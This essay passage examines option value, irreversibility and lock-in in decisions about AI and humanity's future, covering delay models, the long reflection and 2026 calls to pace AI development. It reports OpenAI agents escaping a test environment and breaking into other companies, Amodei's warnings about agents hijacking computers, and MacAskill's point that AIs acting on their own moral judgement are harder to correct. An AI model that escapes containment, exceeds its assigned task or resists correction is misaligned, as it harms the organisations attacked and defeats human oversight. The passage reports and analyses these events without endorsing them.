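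In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that such cases are rarer than economists had thought. They say the effect holds if someone who expects to learn more makes a first choice at least as flexible as that of someone who expects to learn less. The effect means that the prospect of learning should count in favour of flexibility, though perhaps not enough to change the decision, so waiting is not always best.

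Saving can be an exception to the rule that expecting to learn more favors keeping options open. A woman has a sum of money to spend over three periods. After the first period, but before she decides how much to save in the second, she will learn what return those second-period savings will earn. Saving as much as possible in the first period would keep the most options open, since she cannot recover money she has spent. But if she strongly prefers to spend similar amounts in each period, the prospect of learning can lead her to save less. She expects the information to help her use her money better and leave her better off later, so she spends more now to even out her spending.

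Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich suggested that the effect could not be separated from people's dislike of risk. But in simulations by Narain and colleagues, the effect failed only when people were reluctant to shift spending between periods, regardless of how much they disliked risk. Narain and colleagues consider this a special case. It may be less unusual when the periods are generations, because someone who wants to share welfare evenly among generations might be similarly reluctant to shift spending between them.

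The other exception arises when benefits rise, fall and rise again as the investment grows. Narain and colleagues think few ordinary economic problems follow this pattern, and a small change to the best-known example restores the irreversibility effect. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that the effect holds if information is worth more to people who have more flexibility.

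It can also be hard to tell which choice is the flexible one. Narain and colleagues discuss a firm that must buy its machines before it knows what price its product will fetch, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily do the machines' job, buying few machines lets the firm choose from a wider range of output later, but if they can't, buying many does. A government unsure how dangerous AI will become has a similar problem. Holding back might keep its options open, but might also leave it unable to influence what others build.

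### What to weigh before a hard-to-reverse step

In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, Schubert and Garfinkel give most weight to how good a strategy would be if kept permanently, how much it costs to adopt, and how hard it is to reverse. A strategy that is much better than the alternatives may be worth adopting even if it can't be reversed. They also consider uncertainty about each of these factors. If people already know how valuable a strategy is, or have no way of finding out, being able to reverse it has no value.

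People often know least about the strategies that are hardest to reverse. For example, a movement that had already allied itself with a political party would probably still be in that alliance, so most movements deciding whether to form one have never experienced the result. One hard-to-reverse step can also change the benefits and drawbacks of another in unpredictable ways, which is a reason not to take several at once.

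Flexibility is worth more to movements that expect to last for decades and to people who might change their goals. Overconfident people undervalue it because they picture a few futures in detail and forget that in others they might badly want the option they gave up. For these reasons, Schubert and Garfinkel recommend spending more on research and small-scale tests when a strategy would be hard to abandon.

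One reader called the article's title "pretty tautological". The title's claim does follow almost directly from the definitions, but the considerations still help in judging how much option value a particular step would destroy.

Refusing an irreversible step once may not preserve the option of not taking it for long. If a movement keeps getting the chance to take the step, and the yearly probability that it does so stays above some minimum, it will almost surely take it eventually. To keep the total probability under 10 percent for a thousand years, the yearly probability would have to be about one in 10,000. Schubert and Garfinkel therefore advise the effective altruism movement to decide whether it wants to end up in the state that such a step leads to and, if not, to think about how to prevent it. Safeguards strong enough to last would probably be hard to reverse too, so the movement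 would need some confidence that it would never want to take the step.

### Rivals and the unilateralist's curse

The government in the worked example controlled when the step would happen. Now suppose there is a probability q that a rival acts first during the year, with an outcome worth −40 to the government. Including the 10 units that waiting costs, the government then ends up with −50. Waiting is worth

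(1 − q) × 50 + q × (−50) = 50 − 100q.

Waiting is worth more than the 20 units from acting now only if q, the chance that a rival acts first, is below 0.3. If each rival independently has a 5 percent chance of acting first, the government should wait when it has six rivals but act at once when it has seven. Its rivals may be making the same calculation, so they may all hurry even though they would all prefer to wait. An agreement that reduced q from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the value of waiting from 0 to 40 units.

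Actors with the same goal can also act too early. Schubert and Garfinkel call this the "unilateralist's curse", a term from a paper by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg. The more people who can take a step alone, such as publishing a model's weights, the more likely it is that somebody will, whether or not it is a good idea. For example, if one guest tells the guest of honor about a surprise party, the others cannot restore the surprise.

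Suppose a step has a true value of −10 for everyone, and each actor estimates that value with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 10. Each actor then has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile. If five actors each act on their own estimate, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 percent, and with twenty it is 97 percent. Good intentions do not prevent this, because the actor with the highest estimate decides for everyone. If the five actors decided by majority vote instead, the chance of going ahead would be about 3 percent.

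Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that members of a group discuss irreversible steps or defer to one another. This helps less if the members all make the same mistake, perhaps because they have read the same reports. Giving every member a veto would create the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic member would then decide. Schubert and Garfinkel note that a veto can be reversed if the group can still take the step later. The unilateralist's curse is a much smaller danger for irreversible steps that need many people's cooperation.

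### What delay costs

Waiting can cause permanent losses too. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that an enormous number of people could live around other stars, and that each year of delay in settling there permanently loses some of those lives. Yet Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. If a civilisation could last a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth as much as ten million extra years, so a delay of a few centuries to achieve this would lose far less than it gained.

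Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people alive now, which makes delay look much more harmful. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligent AI could cure diseases and reverse ageing, a ten-year delay might result in around 600 million avoidable deaths. This is an upper limit, since treatments would take time to reach everyone and some people would still die in accidents.

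His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left to live on average. If medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching with a probability x of killing everyone therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. This doesn't mean that people should accept such a risk when they could reduce it by waiting, and most of the paper concerns how long to wait.

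How long to wait before launching AI depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year, the best delay under Bostrom's basic formula is about nine years. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, launching at once is best, because the small reduction in risk would not justify the deaths that occur during the wait. If it falls by 90 percent a year, the best delay is less than two years.

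The formula probably exaggerates the harm from short delays. It turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Most people alive today are young enough that their risk of dying is low now and will rise later. With a death rate of 1 percent a year, which is roughly right for the next two decades, the formula gives a delay of about 17 years instead of nine, and a risk at launch of 8 percent instead of 19 percent.

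In a more realistic version, nobody knows the risk at first, but safety tests provide evidence about it. The best plan is then for developers to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This is the same reasoning as in the treaty example, and it has the same weakness. As Bostrom says, tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to let the results change their decision.

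Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the system itself. If so, they would learn less by waiting at an earlier stage. He recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. This advice assumes that a system that might be very dangerous to release is safe enough to study.

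A delay can also last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. The people deciding when to launch might likewise postpone each time the date arrived. Even if each of them reasoned consistently, they might always be neither very old nor very ill, and so prefer to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, unless a single company, country or international body controlled the timing.

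In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In reply to critics in the paper's LessWrong discussion, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, though he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on whose lives we count. About 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year, so if we count only people alive now, a year's delay must reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If we also count the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's 2013 estimate, a reduction of less than a millionth of a percentage point is enough.

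People who care mainly about future generations still have some reason to hurry if something else might destroy civilisation while they wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs such dangers against the risk from AI. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year, superintelligence would remove them, and the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year. It is then worth waiting until the risk from AI is about 1 percent, when another year would reduce it by only 0.1 percentage points. Starting from 50 percent, that would take about 37 years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept even greater risks.

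### Would later generations use their options well?

Extinction is irreversible, which gives people a reason to prevent it even if they doubt that the future will be good. If humanity survives, wiser successors can still decide whether to settle space, or even whether civilisation should continue. The EA Forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* quotes several writers who think this argument is much weaker than it looks.

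The numbers from the treaty example illustrate their objection. Suppose a surviving civilisation has a 60 percent chance of being worth 100 and a 40 percent chance of containing such terrible suffering that it is worth −100. If people in a bad future always recognised the problem and stopped, survival would be worth 60. But the worst futures are probably bad because cruel or indifferent people, or AI systems, control them, and such rulers are the least likely to stop. If nobody in a bad future ever stops, survival is worth 20 and the option to stop adds nothing. If people stop in one bad future out of ten, survival is worth 24.

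Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz make this objection in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They still think preventing extinction is good on balance, but they consider option value a small part of the reason. Lukas Gloor, also quoted in the post, adds that if thoughtful altruists controlled the future, they would already have averted most bad outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from events unexpectedly passing a point of no return. Anthony DiGiovanni points out that survival may not keep the choice open for long if people settle distant stars before they have reflected together.

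Even careful reflection may not be enough. A commenter on the post argued that an open option is most valuable to the person who will use it, whereas humanity may make choices that this person would hate. AI systems that wanted to turn the universe into paperclips could also reflect at length, but perhaps only on details such as the paperclips' colour and not on whether to make them.

Gloor nevertheless thinks option value raises the priority of preventing extinction "quite a bit". Our descendants may discover facts that change everyone's view of what is dangerous, and even a careful civilisation will have some risks left to reduce. Bostrom's version of the argument is less vulnerable to the objection. In 2013 he wrote that people who are unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve, and ideally improve, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Humanity would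 lose most of that ability under a cruel dictator, even if everyone survived.

The objection is not a case for extinction, and the post explicitly says it does not recommend anything that would make extinction more likely. In the example, survival is worth 20 units even if the option is worthless. But the objection gives people a reason to improve the future as well as secure it. If people would stop in 10% of bad futures, raising that share by one percentage point would add 0.4 units, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add 0.24, though nobody knows which increase would be easier to achieve.

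### Precaution and expected value

A typical precautionary rule forbids steps that might cause serious and irreversible harm until there is good evidence that they are safe. In the original treaty example, following this rule and maximizing expected value both lead to waiting, because waiting does little harm and provides information, and no rival can act first.

Expected value and a strict precautionary rule disagree if the odds are already very good. Suppose a treaty has a 99 percent chance of being worth 100 and a 1 percent chance of being worth −100. Signing now has an expected value of 98, while waiting a year to find out whether the treaty is good has an expected value of only 89. The strict rule would still require the wait. The two can also disagree if waiting teaches people nothing, since the rule might then forbid the step forever, however favourable the odds.

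The rule helps little when both choices are irreversible. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible as well as its benefits, for example when it requires equipment with only one use. Similarly, one person might oppose building superintelligence because it could kill everyone, and another might oppose a ban because it could become permanent and deprive billions of people of much longer lives. Both could appeal to precaution, so they would have to compare the probabilities and sizes of the losses, as in an expected value calculation.

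Someone who maximizes expected value can be more or less cautious than an ordinary precautionary rule requires, depending on whose lives they count. Someone who counts all future generations might accept a delay of thousands of years to remove a tiny risk, while someone who counts only people alive now might accept a risk that no precautionary rule would allow.

The best argument for a rule is that people estimate badly. If the treaty's real chance of being good were 45 percent instead of 60, signing now would be worth −10 instead of 20, and an overconfident government would not notice the difference. When many actors can each take the same step, whoever takes it has probably overestimated its value. A rule requiring independent evidence or other people's agreement could then produce better results than letting each actor follow its own calculation. Such a rule would do harm where the step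 was good and delay was harmful, so even choosing a rule depends on rough estimates of how often each kind of mistake occurs.

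## Proposals to delay, limit or choose what becomes permanent

People who fear that too much will be permanently decided this century have proposed postponing the biggest decisions, giving new rules an expiry date, and deliberately making a few good rules permanent. Each proposal preserves some possible futures and rules out others. Each also leaves someone in charge in the meantime and must eventually end in some way.

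### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for delay is the "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what is worth doing before it does anything irreversible. In Ord's strategy for humanity, as the EA Forum post *What is existential security* explains, people first make existential risk low and keep it low, then reflect, and only then pursue their full potential. Nobody has to know yet which world would be best. Ord said in *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, that the present task is only to avoid the worlds that are clearly among the worst.

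MacAskill had described the idea earlier, in interviews quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). He imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and on another occasion suggested a million years. He compared this to someone thinking before choosing a career. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of its life as seven hours of an 80-year human life. Waiting would also lose little territory. Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that the expansion of the universe reduces humanity's potential by about one part in five billion each year, so a 10,000-year delay would reduce it by about 0.0002 percent.

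During the reflection, MacAskill wanted people to commit only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as greater knowledge, empathy and cooperation. He thought it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. AI could supply arguments, while people made the judgements themselves or handed them over to AI very gradually. If people never agreed, they could compromise, for instance by giving each of the ten billion people about a thousand galaxies and letting them trade. He wasn't sure this was the best procedure, and said the setup of the reflection needed much more thought.

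Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity could not reach this period without first making the choices people are supposed to examine during it. Ending the danger of nuclear war might require a world government, or one country that dominated all the others. MacAskill also imagined that the participants might have enhanced their intelligence, but whether to alter human nature is one of the main questions they would need to discuss.

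Keeping the reflection going raises the same problem. A group might gain more by settling space early than it would lose by ending the reflection, and groups that expect someone else to end it have little reason to wait. If a hundred groups could launch ships, each group's chance of launching would have to stay below about one in 9.5 million a year for the reflection to have a 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could prevent a launch. About 500 generations would live under these institutions, and the philosophers might come to defend the society that supported them, as Aristotle defended slavery.

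This is a strong objection to a reflection that starts with every question open, but a reflection could be useful with only some questions open. A ban on launching ships and on the most dangerous weapons would leave religions, families and most laws alone. How much such a ban settled would depend on how narrow its enforcers' powers were and whether anyone could remove those enforcers. AI systems might enforce a narrow treaty without a world government, if countries could verify what those systems were built to do. It is also unclear who would decide that the reflection was over, and the people in charge would have an obvious reason to say that it should continue.

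Stocker argues that even if powerful computers could finish the reflection in a few days, humanity might still make a disastrous choice while building them.

### The 2026 calls to slow AI

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

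The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that this had forced the company to pause training, and that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

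OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. About 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed it on the day it appeared, according to a count reproduced in the blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The statement calls for an "option to buy time", which is an argument from option value. It does not mention irreversibility or lock-in. Losing control of AI could well be irreversible, but the statement leaves readers to draw that conclusion. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised this restraint. He wrote that a bridge would close immediately if experts disagreed about it as they do about AI, with some seeing a small chance of disaster and others a very large one. Zvi thinks the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because it let people with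 different views of the danger all sign.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. He was convinced by the fact that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked systems outside their assigned task. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. He also warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could build networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. These reasons for slowing down do not depend on anything becoming permanent.

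Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Companies could still train models under the proposal. Elon Musk, who endorsed it, expected research to continue at about the same speed while companies held back some of what they had built, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, the public would gain time to adapt, but the companies' private systems would move further ahead of everyone else's.

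Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. The commentator Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei had said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips. The two governments whose agreement matters most therefore disagree about who should be ahead during a slowdown.

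*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic had done voluntarily. Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. This implies that events could go differently, but not that their results will last. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence to set a good example, and so encourages its rivals to race too.

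MacAskill's case for slowing AI has more to do with lock-in. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined a century of technological change happening in ten years, with people thinking no faster than they do now. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the decisions, thought the Americans would probably have acted much more aggressively if they had had only a day to decide. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that slowing the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, could postpone many pivotal decisions at once.

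MacAskill treats a slowdown by rival countries as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country gains 3 units in a year when both go slowly and 1 when both race, while a country that races alone gains 5. After the first time either cheats, both race from then on. If the contest has a 90 percent chance of continuing each year, going slowly is worth 30 units and cheating is worth 14. If that chance is 40 percent, going slowly is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. Cooperation is therefore fragile if a country that cheats can win before the other responds, and very fast AI progress might make that possible. MacAskill hopes spies would discover cheating quickly, and that leaders who are already powerful would not want to gamble on a new world order.

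A country with a large lead could slow down without anyone else's agreement. But it would decide alone when to speed up again, which might give it the lasting dominance that MacAskill wants to prevent.

### Rules that expire

People can also avoid some permanent mistakes by making new rules temporary. MacAskill proposes that major laws and institutions should lapse after perhaps 20 years unless reauthorised. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who told Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. But if AI brought a century of change every decade, a 20-year law would stay in force through two centuries' worth of change. MacAskill suggests a law could instead expire after computers had done a certain amount of work.

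His main example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members joined under interim agreements, began to negotiate definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Because the first terms were temporary, countries other than the United States were more willing to join.

An expiry date protects people only if they still have some power when it arrives. Suppose two countries share control of an AI project for ten years, with all the computers in one of them. When the agreement lapses, the host country may keep the computers. Some expiries also allow irreversible steps, such as sending ships to claim other stars as soon as a ban on doing so lapses. MacAskill acknowledges that rivals might also use enormous resources competing for influence before each renewal.

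Good rules would expire along with bad ones. A useful protection with a 90 percent chance of renewal every 20 years has only a 35 percent chance of lasting two centuries.

A commitment may disappear even sooner if its maker can revise it at any time. Outlook India describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as requiring additional safeguards as the company's models reach certain levels of capability and risk. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

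One argument for this change is that a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But a pledge to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, which is especially likely in a close race. The change kept Anthropic's options open but removed a protection for people who had relied on the pledge. A company could make such a pledge harder to drop, without making it permanent, by requiring a year's notice or the consent of an outside body.

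In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes the more general aim of reaching "viatopia", which he defines as a stage at which society is heading towards one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia. MacAskill prefers this aim to designing a perfect society, because earlier generations' utopias now look dreadful. He also prefers it to solving urgent problems one at a time, because that approach gives little guidance on whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

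His provisional list of what such a society needs includes wealth, advanced technology, very little risk of catastrophe, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. Wealth and technology would be just as useful to dictators, who could use them to make their rule permanent. The list also includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible and being stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. A society can't do both completely, because any arrangement that nobody can overturn rules out some futures.

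### A few permanent rules

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that ruling out some futures may be necessary. A society left open to every change will probably settle into a stable state eventually. That state could be terrible, and only lasting safeguards could rule that out permanently. The paper suggests that it might be good to have an institution that can change only through a few endorsed processes, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* uses the term "lock-in paradox" for the need to lock in some things to prevent a worse lock-in.

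Even a very short list of permanent rules would exclude a lot. Suppose the founders of a world treaty choose only three: nobody may punish people for criticising the rules or the rulers, people can remove their leaders at regular elections, and soldiers and military AI must put the law above any person's orders.

Ord writes in *The Precipice* that the more people encourage rigorous and rational debate, the more an idea's truth helps it to spread. This is a reason to protect debate, but a rule protecting it would stop a religious community from punishing heresy, even if nearly all its members wanted to. The rule would also need an exception for information like instructions for making a plague, and officials could stretch that exception to silence a critic.

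The rule about elections would exclude hereditary monarchs and wise AI guardians, but it would allow a president who never aged and kept winning. It would also have to specify who votes. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital. If they could vote, they would soon have nearly all the votes, and if they couldn't, the rule would permanently exclude most of the population. He says he has no good answer. The founders could leave the question to later voters, but they would still have to choose the first voters.

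The rule about soldiers would prevent AI systems from helping a president seize power. It would also stop soldiers from refusing, on grounds of conscience, to enforce an unjust law.

The founders would then have to decide whether anyone could amend the rules. If nobody could, later generations would be stuck with the founders' mistakes. If a simple majority could, voters might abolish elections in a moment of panic. A compromise would be to hold a vote every 20 years and require three successive wins. An amendment with only passing support and a 10 percent chance of winning each vote would win all three in a given series 0.1 percent of the time, while one with lasting support and a 90 percent chance each time would do so 73 percent of the time.

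However, if such an enthusiasm kept recurring, it would have about a 4 percent chance of succeeding within a thousand years and a 36 percent chance within ten thousand. These figures also assume that the winners of one vote cannot influence the next, so debate would have to stay free throughout.

MacAskill's book suggests international norms or laws to prevent any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law prevents one company from dominating a market. Robin Hanson thinks the danger lies in enforcing such rules. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) guesses that values would converge much faster under a central power strong enough to enforce them, or to protect a long reflection, than through competition. He suspects that many people want such regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose out in open competition.

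Hanson's objection is strongest against rules that require constant supervision of everyone, such as limits on population, and weaker against rules that rival countries can enforce on one another without a central authority. He also observes that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely while their values change a great deal. If so, a world regulator's values might change too, which would make a permanent tyranny less likely but a permanent guarantee of free debate harder to secure.

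A long delay might also make lock-in more likely. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that another century of research on aligning AI would do this, though probably only slightly. This is plausible, because rulers could use the same research to build AI systems that never abandoned the rulers' goals. The commenter also worried that the delay would restrict innovation and allow institutions to decay.

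### What would help if lock-in is unlikely

Most of *How to Make the Future Better* is about smaller steps. MacAskill warns that nobody has vetted them thoroughly and that many may be misguided or even harmful.

Several proposals aim to keep power divided. Governments could require AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. They could also buy military AI from several suppliers and let more than one branch of government oversee it. Democracies other than the United States could build more advanced chip factories and data centres, which would give them bargaining power. These measures would be useful even against a dictatorship that lasted only ten years, so the case for them does not depend on lock-in.

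MacAskill also describes an argument for concentrating power. In the example, the value of the future is the product of five factors, such as how well people treat digital minds and how well they use space. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If five groups decide independently, the expected value of the future is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. If a single ruler decides all five and gets the same score on each, it is 1/6, or about 0.17, although no individual decision is better on average. Concentration helps because a low score on any one factor lowers the whole product, so good decisions are worth more when they occur in the same future. MacAskill finds this intriguing but urges caution, given the terrible record of centralised power.

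MacAskill would like AI systems to have something like moral character, so that they push back when a user's aims are bad. Ideally they would want to do what is right while remaining unsure what that is. An AI with a flawed moral view would probably try to preserve it, whereas one with a flawed method of moral reasoning might correct itself. But an AI that acts on its own moral judgement may be harder for people to correct, and MacAskill accepts that this could be a serious trade-off. Good advice from AI would be valuable in almost any future. He also hopes that an AI with decent values would build something worthwhile if it ever took control, which would matter much more if its rule lasted.

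MacAskill's proposals on collective decisions would bring benefits soon. Most democracies ask voters to name one candidate, which reveals very little about what they want. Under approval voting, they can support as many candidates as they like. MacAskill notes that people rarely change such procedures, because any change shifts power from some groups to others. A new international institution should therefore test several procedures, perhaps in simulations, before it adopts one. Even if the choice proved easy to reverse, the tests would have improved the institution's first decisions.

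The proposals on space depend most on lock-in. One, which MacAskill credits to Ord, would have new laws or treaties include a clause forbidding travel beyond the solar system without international agreement. The clause achieves little if territory in space will keep changing hands, but it also requires little sacrifice while nobody can leave. Suppose that getting it adopted takes 1 unit of effort and that it would be worth 1,000 units if the first claims turned out to be permanent. It is then worth adding if the chance of permanent claims is more than 0.1 percent, provided that the clause itself does no harm.

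Slowing AI would have far greater drawbacks, since it would also delay new medicines. It could still be worthwhile even if values were never locked in, because it would give researchers more time to prevent accidents and an AI takeover. MacAskill suggests limited measures such as compulsory safety tests for AI used in AI research, or international caps on the number of new chips or power stations each year. A single international project could slow development further by ending the race, but it would put superintelligence under one authority. Someone who mainly fears an AI takeover might accept that, while someone who mainly fears a permanent dictatorship might prefer several competing projects, even if they moved faster.
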